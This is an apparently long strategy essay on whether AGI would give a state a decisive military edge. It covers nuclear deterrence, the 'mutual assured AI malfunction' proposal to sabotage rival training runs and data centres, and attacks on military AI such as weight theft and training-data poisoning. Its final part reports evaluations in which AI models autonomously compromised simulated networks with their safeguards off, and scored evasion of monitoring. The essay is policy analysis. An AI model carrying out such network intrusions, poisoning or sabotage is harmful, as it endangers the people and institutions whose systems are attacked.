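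Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most. He compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more tends to win. Suppose Arden would accept a 2% risk to seize a province that Belmar regards as its heartland, and Belmar would accept 5% to keep it. Arden drops out first, however good its drones are. If the dispute is instead about a fishing ground for which Belmar would accept only a 0.5% risk and Arden would accept more, Belmar drops out first.

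There are real cases of this. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons, and Ukraine occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. Both attackers were weaker than their opponents and had no nuclear weapons. An attacker with AGI would probably find more opportunities of this kind. Fearon agrees that the first state to exploit AGI on the battlefield might take marginal territory, even from a nuclear power.

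Covert action is even harder to deter. In his chapter of that volume, Karl Mueller argues that attacks below some threshold carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, and that neither side is likely to know in advance where the threshold is. A series of unexplained factory fires might stay below it. Belmar might also be unable to prove who was responsible, and a state that expects to remain anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation.

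Belmar also couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over Arden's companies putting Belmar's out of business. If AGI made Arden's economy grow several times faster, Arden could buy up Belmar's suppliers, attract its allies and decide who got access to the best AI. Belmar would keep its territory and government but lose most of its influence. Nuclear retaliation might therefore prevent Arden from winning a decisive strategic advantage by force, but Belmar could still follow Arden's wishes on most things.

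### Mutual assured AI malfunction

An attack on Arden's AI could counter many of the things that nuclear retaliation does not, because the same computers would drive its hacking, propaganda and economic growth. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a threat of sabotage on this basis in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The sabotage could range from covert interference in a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, to physical attacks on data centres. If every state expected this, none would dare to seek dominance through AI. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM.

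MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM threatens to act before a rival's project succeeds (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*). The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with no human researchers involved. Hendrycks and Khoja think this could turn one country's small lead into an overwhelming one, or leave nobody in control of the AI. They want states to agree on the warning signs, to go through a known series of escalating lesser measures before using force, and to move to inspections within some years.

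Sabotage appeals to Belmar because it takes less skill than invention. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading AI projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. When they wrote in September 2025, most AI companies had lax security, and the best chips came through a fragile supply chain. A state could exploit all these weaknesses with spies and missiles.

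Mazarr summarises the objections that he, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller made in an earlier essay. They doubt that the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also doubt that either would know when to strike, because no obvious threshold separates a tolerable AI project from an intolerable one, and spies are unlikely to report on progress reliably enough to justify a war. Each side would be close to paranoid about the other, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

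In 1949 American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute, some senior American officials still did not want to believe the test had happened. A superintelligence would leave no such traces in the air. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) acknowledge.

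Rehman and his co-authors also question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They observe, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that halting a project is about as bad for a state as losing it to an attack. Suppose Arden thinks Belmar's sabotage has a 60% chance of working. Arden then has a 40% chance of keeping its project if it carries on, and no chance if it stops. The threat deters Arden only if the attack would also do it some other harm, such as starting a wider war.

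Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful against a state determined to race. Arden would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research, and it might choose slower methods that alarmed its rivals less. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. On thresholds, they note that no state has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. They also think any race to superintelligence would carry many of the same dangers, with or without a policy of sabotage.

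The last point is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection about credibility. The power grid comparison is also weaker than it looks, since everyone can see when the lights go out, while outsiders may not notice that an AI company has stopped using human researchers. Mazarr and his colleagues make a good case that neither side could count on stopping a large, well-defended rival, and Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that slowing one down is possible.

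Mazarr disagrees more deeply with them about how superintelligence would arrive. He expects it to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. If he is right, Belmar has less need to strike and no obvious time to do it. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because it requires both sides to keep the ability to strike first, while peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to win by doing so.

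### Attacks on data, software and computing

Armed forces already study how to attack AI that an opponent has deployed. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (2026), written with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, draws on expert interviews, a workshop and scenario exercises. It divides AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and considers how an enemy could attack each with hacking, physical force or electromagnetic weapons. An attacker might steal a model's weights, plant false examples in its training data, blind the sensors that feed it, or cut the cables and satellite links that carry its results.

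The workshop participants also considered how NATO should respond to a hypothetical mass attack by AI-guided drones on the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, hacking and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. Another option was a small nuclear explosion designed to produce an electromagnetic pulse, which can burn out electronics over a wide area. In principle this comes close to a general countermeasure, since AI needs working circuits for any task. The participants judged it highly escalatory and politically unacceptable over NATO territory. For a nuclear-armed Belmar, few disputes would justify such an explosion, just as few would justify nuclear retaliation.

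The study also concluded that people are the most vulnerable element of military AI, more so than data, algorithms or computers. They click on false links, trust a machine too much and lose skills they no longer practise. Belmar could exploit these weaknesses with ordinary espionage. But the study relies on expert judgement and imagined scenarios, and it concerns current and near-future systems, whereas a superintelligence might need far fewer people around it.

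Chinese military theory includes a similar approach. Its writers have for years described modern war as a confrontation between whole systems, in which one side tries to paralyse the other by attacking the command posts, sensors and data links that hold its forces together. They developed this "system destruction warfare" to counter the networked American military, well before the present generation of AI. Forces that depend on AI would have even more such links, so the theory would readily apply to them. China has never tried these attacks in a major war, so it is unclear how well they would work.

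Roman Kutuzov, relaying reports in the Guardian, writes that Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and that millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi afterwards couldn't pay for taxis, order food or check their bank balances. The newspaper believed this was the first time a country at war had deliberately attacked commercial data centres. According to the flyingpenguin blog post *Datacenters Are America’s National Security Blunder Vulnerable to Small Drones*, Amazon told customers to back up their data and move it to other regions manually.

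If these press accounts are right, a state far behind in AI disrupted the computers of one of the world's richest technology companies. This is only somewhat encouraging for Belmar, because the buildings were just across the Gulf from Iran and the reported damage was to banking and shopping. Most of the leading American AI companies' computers are in the United States, which is much harder to reach, and nobody has reported that the strikes slowed the development of a leading model.

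### Dispersing and hardening the computers

The obvious response for Arden is to spread its computers out. Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, recommend dispersing data centres geographically and want governments to treat them as critical infrastructure. The industry has partly been doing the opposite by building huge campuses for AI, which Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect to become high-value strategic targets.

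Ordinary backup arrangements may not help much in a war. Cloud companies keep copies of data in separate groups of buildings called availability zones, which are tens of kilometres apart, close enough to keep the copies fully synchronised. This works well against a fire or a power cut, which is unlikely to strike two zones on the same day, but flyingpenguin points out that an enemy can deliberately hit all of them.

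Dispersing Arden's computers protects a trained model better than it protects the training of a new one. A trained model is a file, so Arden could keep copies at hundreds of sites, and Belmar would have to destroy nearly all of them to take the model out of use. Training is harder to disperse because it needs huge numbers of chips that exchange data constantly. Companies have begun to train across several sites, but long distances make this slower and more complicated. Belmar's attacks are therefore more likely to delay Arden's next AI than to eliminate its current one.

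Even the delay could be short. Suppose Arden has 100 units of computing power and is on course to have 300 a year from now. Belmar destroys 90 of them in a single night. If chip factories keep running and Arden has somewhere to put the new chips, it adds 200 units during the year and ends with 210. On its original path of steady growth, it would have reached 210 after about eight months, so the attack sets Arden back roughly four months. To cause a longer delay, Belmar would have to keep attacking or destroy the chip factories as well. Many of the most advanced factories are in Taiwan, and Belmar may need chips from them too.

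Concealment, thick walls and air defences would make the attacker's job harder again. But Mueller notes that the defender has to pay for these in advance, and that protecting most of an AI industry achieves little if the enemy can attack whatever part is left exposed. For example, Arden might guard its data centres, but Belmar could attack the power lines or the researchers instead.

Proponents and critics of MAIM give opposite advice on hardening AI infrastructure. Mazarr, a critic, wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its infrastructure to discourage attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, warn against hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because rivals fear a project they cannot sabotage. Both can be right, since better protection makes later attacks less likely to succeed but may persuade a frightened rival to attack before that protection is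 in place.

### When fear leads to preventive attack

A preventive attack is meant to weaken an adversary before an expected conflict, because the attacker thinks its position will be worse later. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which the pursuit of AGI might lead to such an attack. It concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

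This is unwelcome for Belmar, which might expect its own fear to be the main danger. A leading state that already has AGI would have new capabilities to use and a clear idea of what it could lose if a rival caught up. By contrast, a state that is behind has to attack a stronger opponent based on a forecast.

A government decides whether to attack by comparing what it expects from waiting with what it expects from fighting, and it relies on its own estimates of the risk, even if they are wrong. Suppose Belmar's leaders put the loss from falling under Arden's control at 100 and the loss from attacking Arden's data centres, including the risk of a wider war, at 20. If they think an attack would lower Arden's chance of gaining control from 30% to 20%, it would reduce their expected loss from Arden's control by only 10, so they don't attack. If they think it would lower the chance from 80% to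 40%, the reduction is 40, so they attack.

This is why Mueller emphasizes what leaders believe. Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders saw no tolerable alternative, and he thinks Chinese leaders could feel much the same if they expected to lose the race decisively. Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrents are safe may be correct, but it will not prevent such a war unless the government that feels threatened accepts it.

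Rivals have some reasons to wait rather than attack the leader's AI. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. The threat of nuclear retaliation also helps deter a large attack on American data centres, but it is much less effective against small, deniable sabotage. Mueller worries that a small conflict could grow into a large one. He also points out that a state with almost nothing to lose from an attack has little reason not to try it, even with a poor chance of success.

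He advises a government that leads the race not to oversell what AGI could do in war, and to talk to its rival about risks they share. But he concedes that the American government has relatively little say in the matter. The companies building AI need investors, so they have a strong reason to promise as much as they can.

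## Earlier technologies that changed every part of war

Steam power, electricity and computers each spread to nearly every part of war. Radar, torpedo boats and small drones each changed only one part, so someone can accept the history of those weapons and still expect a general AI to outrun countermeasures because it would change every part at once. States that fell behind in steam power, electricity or computers are a closer match for Belmar than Germany with its radar, and some of them kept their independence.

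### Wide effects that take decades

Ding and Dafoe, in *Engines of power* (2023), argue that studies of military innovation have focused on narrow inventions, such as aircraft carriers, and neglected general-purpose technologies. These technologies keep improving for a long time, but people get the full benefit only after making other changes too. Factories, for example, gained most from electricity once each machine had its own motor.

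Ding and Dafoe call the effect of such technologies on armed forces a "general-purpose military transformation". It reaches almost every branch, and it also strengthens the forces indirectly because more productive factories can make more weapons. It happens slowly because soldiers first need new skills, equipment and ways of working. Nuclear fission, by contrast, changed world politics but had only a few military uses.

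Ding and Dafoe argue that such technologies favor states whose civilian industry is strong in them. To electrify, an army needs generators, but it also needs large numbers of engineers, suppliers and repair shops, most of which it finds in the civilian economy. A state with a weak industry is therefore at a disadvantage in every application at once, which is close to what we would expect of AI if the breadth claim is true. Other scholars expect such technologies to narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces, because private companies develop them and the knowledge spreads quickly.

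### Electricity and the Russian army

The first practical dynamos date from 1866. Over the following decades, inventors and journalists predicted electric rays of destruction and guns that would make war impossible. Armed forces instead got searchlights, telephones, radio and electrical systems for aiming and firing guns. Together these changed how ships and armies fought, though none of them won a war alone.

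Armed forces took decades to adopt radio fully. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, and navies first used them in war in 1904. In 1914 the Royal Navy still had only a patchy global network, and the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have begun using radio widely in 1899 but took another 15 years because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Armies also struggled to keep skilled people. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

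The indirect gains from electricity came later still. Electric motors made mass production much easier, and during the Second World War American factories built over 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

Ding and Dafoe test their claim about industry by comparing Britain with Russia. In 1904 Russian forces jammed the radios of Japanese battleships, one of the first uses of electronic countermeasures in combat. Russia also had skilled specialists in electric mines, but it had no leading electrical companies of its own and imported important parts. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. Its operators lacked the training to encrypt their messages, so the Germans could read its marching orders. The Germans took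 about 100,000 prisoners.

Russia did much better with submarines, which depended less on a broad electrical industry. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and in 1912 launched the world's first submarine minelayer. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels and Russia's newest class sank eight. Ding and Dafoe conclude that general poverty or a conservative military culture can't fully explain Russia's failure with electricity, since both would have held back its submarines too.

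This is good evidence that a state can match its rivals in one weapon and still fall behind in a general-purpose technology. Russia was good at jamming, a piecemeal countermeasure, but its army was still short of telephones ten years later. However, this is only one case, and Britain and Russia fought on the same side, so comparing them does not show what happens when the leader attacks the laggard. Germany did attack Russia, but poor communications were only one of the Russian army's problems at Tannenberg. In the same weeks, the Russian army defeated Austria-Hungary in Galicia with much the same shortage of equipment, and Russia stayed in the war for three more years.

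### Steamships, railways, rifles and quinine

The gaps were much wider in the colonial wars of the 1800s, when European armies gained advantages in transport, weapons, communications and medicine within a few decades. Pruet and colleagues cite the historian Daniel Headrick's *Tools of Empire* on how steamships and quinine extended European military reach. Malaria had long protected much of tropical Africa from European armies. Between 1817 and 1836, nearly half of the British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone died each year, mostly of disease. In 1854 the crew of the steamship *Pleiad* took quinine against malaria on a voyage up the Niger, and all the Europeans on board survived.

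These advantages were greatest when combined. In the late 1890s a British-led army under Herbert Kitchener built a railway across about 370 kilometres of desert to invade Sudan. Trains brought troops, food and sections of gunboats, which engineers assembled on the Nile. At Omdurman in September 1898, about 50,000 Sudanese attacked this army. Its artillery, machine guns and rifles killed around 10,000 of them, while it lost about 50 men.

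Opponents who relied mainly on older weapons and methods could still win battles. In January 1879, about 20,000 Zulus, most of them carrying spears, overran a British camp at Isandlwana and killed more than 1,300 people. Britain sent reinforcements by sea and broke the Zulu army in July. In New Zealand in April 1864, some 230 Māori fighters sheltered from a heavy bombardment in covered trenches at Gate Pā, then drove back an assault by a much larger British force. Such trenches took time to dig, and less than two months later British troops caught a Māori force at Te Ranga before it had finished digging and killed more than a hundred.

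Ethiopia lasted longer because it bought modern weapons. Emperor Menelik II spent years acquiring rifles and artillery, many from France and Russia and some from Italy itself when relations were good. In March 1896 his army of perhaps 100,000 destroyed an Italian-led force of about 17,000 near Adwa. He also benefited from greater numbers and from a poor Italian map that led one column away from the others. But an army with spears would have had little chance against Italian rifles and 56 guns.

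The victory kept Ethiopia independent for 40 years. Menelik could buy weapons because rival powers wanted to sell them, but Ethiopia did not develop the industry to make its own. Italy invaded again in October 1935 with aircraft, tanks and mustard gas, and an arms embargo made it difficult for Ethiopia to buy comparable weapons. Italian troops took the capital in seven months.

Japan bought modern weapons and also built the industry to make them. Two of the four American warships that arrived in July 1853 to demand trade were steamships, and Japan had none. Its leaders later hired foreign engineers, sent students abroad, opened a railway in 1872 and conscripted an army. In May 1905 a Japanese fleet destroyed a Russian one at Tsushima. British yards had built Japan's battleships, but Japan launched a home-built one in 1906.

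China bought two large German battleships in the 1880s but lost to Japan in 1894, although Japan had no modern battleships at the time. A state needs trained crews, ammunition and repair yards to get much use from what it buys. Japan acquired all of these, but about 50 years passed between the arrival of the American ships and its victory at Tsushima. During that time the Western powers were often busy with one another, and none of them tried to conquer Japan.

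### The conquistadors

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the sole owner of superintelligence to the conquistadors, the Spanish adventurers who conquered much of the Americas in the sixteenth century. The comparison implies that a rival would have no time to learn, but they make it in one sentence and don't explain why the Aztecs lost.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. His men had steel swords, armour, crossbows, a few cannon and ocean-going ships, all of them new to the Aztecs. This gave him a broad advantage, but not enough to hold the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. The Aztecs drove the Spaniards out in the summer of 1520 and killed hundreds of them.

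Smallpox and local allies also helped Cortés. The disease, to which the Aztecs had no immunity, reached the city later that year and killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor. Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521 with fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs. Tlaxcalan porters carried the parts of 13 small warships over the mountains to the lake around the city, where the ships cut off its food supply.

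The Aztecs found countermeasures even during the siege. They learned to dodge and drop to the ground when cannon fired, fixed captured swords to long poles to use against horses, and drove stakes into the lake bed to trap the ships. These measures worked for a time in some places, but they did nothing about smallpox or hunger. A supporter of the generality argument can fairly say that the Aztecs answered several threats separately and still lost the war, but they lost largely because of smallpox, which the Spaniards did not control, and the large army of indigenous allies who fought alongside the Spaniards.

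The Mapuche of southern Chile faced similar Spanish weapons and did much better. In 1553 they defeated and killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia. They captured and bred horses, and by the end of the century they had their own cavalry. After 1598 they destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío river, and they remained independent until the 1880s. They never built a steel industry, so copying one important part of a broad advantage may be enough for a weaker side. They also lived in scattered communities, with no capital whose fall could end the war.

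Arden could not count on an epidemic, though it might try to create one. It could more easily find allies by offering Belmar's neighbours weapons, trade or a share of Belmar's territory, and it could think of that without a superintelligence.

### The Gulf War

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner uses a much more recent example, the 1991 Gulf War, to illustrate what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. The American-led Coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery, he says, and the Iraqis had plenty of time to prepare their defences. Yet the ground war lasted 100 hours. He puts Coalition losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraqi losses at 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

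Aschenbrenner writes that the Coalition's technology in the Gulf War "wasn't godlike or unfathomable". The Coalition had guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors, fighter jets and tank sights than Iraq. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as that advantage was.

Some of his figures are uncertain. The political scientist John Mueller argues in *The Perfect Enemy* that the Coalition routed the Iraqis without killing many of them, and that early claims by the military and the press exaggerated the death toll. The Coalition's own losses are more certain. Malkasian (2021) gives 240 dead, or about one soldier in 3,700, compared with between one in 50 and one in 20 in most earlier wars.

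Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argues that technology alone does not explain the coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the six-week bombing campaign, and he estimates that at least 600 of them fought back. The US Marines attacked mostly in 1960s tanks without the newest sights, guns or armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the better-equipped Army. In training battles in California, American units with modern tanks usually lost to a highly skilled American force simulating older Soviet tanks.

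Biddle argues that advanced technology let the Coalition punish Iraqi mistakes far more severely than earlier armies could have. Iraq's Republican Guard piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground, as Western soldiers do. The sand stood out in the flat desert and did not stop modern shells. The Guard also made little effective use of its artillery, and its forward posts failed to warn the main force that the Americans were approaching.

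These mistakes combined at the battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February three troops of American cavalry destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one vehicle to Iraqi fire. The Americans' heat-detecting sights could pick out the sand piles through a sandstorm. After weeks of air attack, Iraqi crews had also learned to leave their tanks and take shelter when they heard explosions. When the ground attack came without warning, many thought it was another air raid, so their tanks were empty in the first minutes.

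Analysts later rebuilt the battle in a computer simulation and ran it again with some of the conditions changed. Biddle reports these American losses, out of 68 vehicles:

| What the analysts changed | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Iraqis receive a warning but stay behind sand piles | About 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but receive no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and receive a warning | Almost 50 |
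| Americans lack thermal sights; Iraqis make both mistakes | 16 |
| Americans lack thermal sights; Iraqis receive a warning but stay behind sand piles | 39 |
| Americans lack thermal sights and control of the air; Iraqis make both mistakes | 40 |
| Americans arrive in a strung-out formation; Iraqis make both mistakes | More than 25 |

Correcting either mistake alone barely helped the Iraqis, because the Americans could still exploit the other one. Correcting both raised American losses to more than 70% of the force, even though the Iraqis still had their old tanks. This is the most useful evidence in these cases on how a broad advantage works. It supports the breadth claim, since Biddle concludes that Iraq would have needed a nearly error-free defence against such a broad lead. But it also shows that a defender can take away much of the value of superior technology by digging in and sending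 a one-word radio message.

However, the simulation assumed that, apart from the two mistakes, Iraqi troops were as skilled as American ones. Reaching that level would have taken years of training.

Daryl Press, another political scientist, argued that either the Coalition's skill or its technology would have been enough on its own. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replies that Press is explaining a one-sided victory, while the surprise was how few attackers died. Nobody had doubted that the Coalition would win. This distinction defends Biddle's argument but limits what Belmar can conclude from it, because a better Iraqi army would probably have killed far more of the attackers but might still have lost Kuwait.

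### Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed the mostly Serb Yugoslav army for 78 days to force it out of Kosovo. This army was much better than the Iraqis at hiding. Its troops put vehicles under trees and in buildings, and made dummy guns from logs and old wheels. They also shot down an American stealth aircraft with a type of missile designed around 1960. A NATO pilot writing for NDU Press (2019) says that Serbian forces also drove civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules did not allow him to attack.

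Just after the war, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff claimed that NATO had destroyed around 120 tanks, 220 armoured personnel carriers and up to 450 artillery pieces and mortars, according to Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report*. NATO lowered these figures that September. A British government answer in Hansard (2000) gives NATO's revised totals as 93 tanks and self-propelled guns hit, with 26 wrecks on the ground, 14 of them tanks. NATO counted 153 successful strikes on personnel carriers, but investigators found only 12 destroyed.

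A leaked American draft report listed only 58 accurate strikes, compared with the 744 that NATO had called confirmed, according to Dejevsky (2000) in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* disputes that anyone suppressed the report and describes it as a working draft by one part of the investigating team.

The Independent gives NATO's breakdown of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Investigators confirmed 26 from wrecks and another 67 from several sources. They rejected 19 as duplicates, couldn't confirm 60, and attributed nine to decoys. NATO said the Serbs had towed the missing wrecks away for repair or spare parts, so the true number of hits could be well above 26, though nobody can show that it was 93.

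By this count, decoys account for only 5% of the reported strikes, although some of the 60 unconfirmed strikes may also have hit decoys. Decoys probably had a larger effect by drawing bombs away from real vehicles. According to a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine, NATO used 956 bombs and missiles against these targets, about ten for each hit it finally claimed and 37 for each wreck investigators found.

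So an army with old equipment preserved most of its vehicles from the most advanced air forces in the world, but Serbia still lost Kosovo. NATO also bombed bridges and power stations, which Serbia could not hide, and Russia pressed the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to accept terms. His army then came out of hiding and withdrew from Kosovo. Concealment had protected the army, but it had not helped the army defend the bridges and power stations or hold Kosovo.

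### Outlasting a stronger opponent

North Vietnam and the Taliban kept fighting until American leaders decided that winning was not worth what it would take. Neither defeated the American armed forces, so these wars don't prove that technology can't win wars, though they are often cited as proof.

American combat troops fought in Vietnam from 1965 to 1973 with helicopters, heavy bombers and computers. American forces dropped thousands of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the North's supply route through Laos, to detect passing trucks. North Vietnamese troops reportedly played recordings of engines to cause false detections, and the supplies kept moving. North Vietnam also had modern technology, including Soviet missiles and fighter aircraft, but it rarely won a large battle against American forces. About 58,000 Americans died, compared with perhaps a million soldiers on the communist side.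 North Vietnam captured Saigon in 1975, two years after the Americans had left.

The Taliban lost Kabul in 2001, about five weeks after the United States began bombing Afghanistan. They returned to power in August 2021, having fought mainly with rifles and home-made bombs and sheltered in Pakistan. About 2,400 American service members had died, far fewer than in Vietnam, but the war had lasted nearly 20 years.

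A country can outlast an opponent without comparable technology, but this is a poor substitute for a countermeasure. Belmar might lose its capital and government for two decades before Arden withdrew. Outlasting Arden also works only if Arden can accept leaving. The strategy did little for the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose opponents had come to settle. Deaths among their own troops helped drive the Americans out, but Arden could reduce its losses by sending machines.

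### How the cases compare

| Case | Breadth of the advantage | How long the lead lasted | Who countered it | Had they acquired the technology first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Signals, lighting, gunnery and factories | At least 20 years between Britain and Russia | Russia, only in places, by jamming radios | Partly, through imports |
| Colonial wars | Transport, weapons, communications and medicine | About 50 years for Japan | Japan; Ethiopia for 40 years | Yes: Japan bought and then built; Ethiopia bought |
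| Spanish conquests | Steel, horses, guns and ships, helped by disease and allies | Two years were enough in Mexico | The Mapuche, for nearly three centuries | Partly: they captured and bred horses |
| Gulf War | Sensors, aircraft, guided weapons and tanks | Iraq never closed the gap | Nobody; Biddle's simulations suggest a skilled army could have raised the cost | Iraq had older weapons of the same kinds |
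| Kosovo | Aircraft, sensors and guided weapons | Throughout the 78 days | The Yugoslav army, by hiding, though Serbia lost the territory | No |
| Vietnam and Afghanistan | Air power, sensors, transport and communications | Throughout both wars | Neither opponent defeated the forces; both outlasted them | North Vietnam in part; the Taliban hardly at all |

The societies that removed an opponent's broad advantage for decades had first acquired at least part of the technology behind it. Those that had not could hide, make victory harder or wait. This supports the generality argument more than the history of single weapons does. But Japan, Ethiopia and the Mapuche removed the advantage after copying only part of the technology, well before they matched their opponents in every area.

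### What AI would have to change

These cases would be a poor guide to AI mainly if the delay between invention and use throughout the armed forces were shorter for AI. Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI followed electricity's timeline, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, the delay could last until around the 2050s. They warn that one case can't settle the matter and that AI differs from electricity in important ways, such as its ability to act autonomously. They also cite evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity faster than older ones did.

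A shorter delay lengthens the leader's lead only if the follower's delay doesn't shrink as much. Suppose Arden and Belmar would each need 40 years to spread a technology through their forces, and Belmar starts five years late, so Arden finishes five years ahead. If AI cuts Arden's time to four years and leaves Belmar's at 40, Arden finishes 41 years ahead, and Belmar has no chance to do what Japan did. If Belmar's time also falls to four years, because it can buy or copy the same tools, Arden's lead is again five years. Those five years would matter more than before if weapons were improving ten times as fast.

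AI could probably remove some causes of delay more easily than others. It could help invent the equipment that a new technology needs, as engineers once had to invent new machine tools for electric factories. It might also replace electricians who would otherwise leave for better pay. Persuading captains who think a radio threatens their authority would be harder. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compares a military that can't absorb AI to a person with a wired jaw at a feast. Armed forces are still slow to adopt the AI they already have.

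Arden would also have to keep others from selling AI to Belmar. Emperor Menelik of Ethiopia had several suppliers, so he could still get weapons after falling out with Italy. If a single country made the only AI worth having, Belmar would be in the position Ethiopia was in by 1935, when it struggled to buy arms abroad.

Finally, AI might make errors even more damaging than they were at 73 Easting, where the Americans needed well-trained crews to exploit the Iraqis' mistakes. An AI that could watch every unit in Belmar's army at once might find a tank company that had not dug in, or a forward post that had stopped reporting, and direct the attack there within minutes.

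## Whether AI improves all parts of military power at once

Arden could find a careless tank company and direct an attack on it within minutes only if its AI were good at both reading sensor data and planning, and if Arden had weapons within reach. The argument's second premise, that a general AI improves many domains together, assumes that these skills and weapons arrive at about the same time. So far AI has advanced much faster at some militarily useful tasks than at others. The clearest public measurements are for hacking.

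### Breaking into networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has models attack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one range, The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to complete, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

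By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview was finishing the range in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Both were easy targets because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. The range imitates a company doing sensitive research, with encrypted internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators, and software that monitors each computer for signs of attack. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the attacker. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest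 cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it could complete. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The price matters to Belmar as much as the success rate does, because at $168 a run, Arden could attack 10,000 networks for about $1.7 million.

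Real networks can be harder or easier to attack than Zero Energy. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one important Windows protection, a mistake in setting up a router let the models reach internal systems from the start, and no human team was watching. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks the test range may be more secure than many working networks. AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

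A separate evaluation suggests that progress can be uneven even within hacking. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, found that GPT-6 Astra consistently exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but had no success against fully hardened ones. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, success on Zero Energy rose from none of the runs to all of the completed ones, while the score for evasion in Irregular's evaluation rose only from 51% to 52%. Arden might therefore get much better at entering Belmar's networks without getting better at staying hidden in them.

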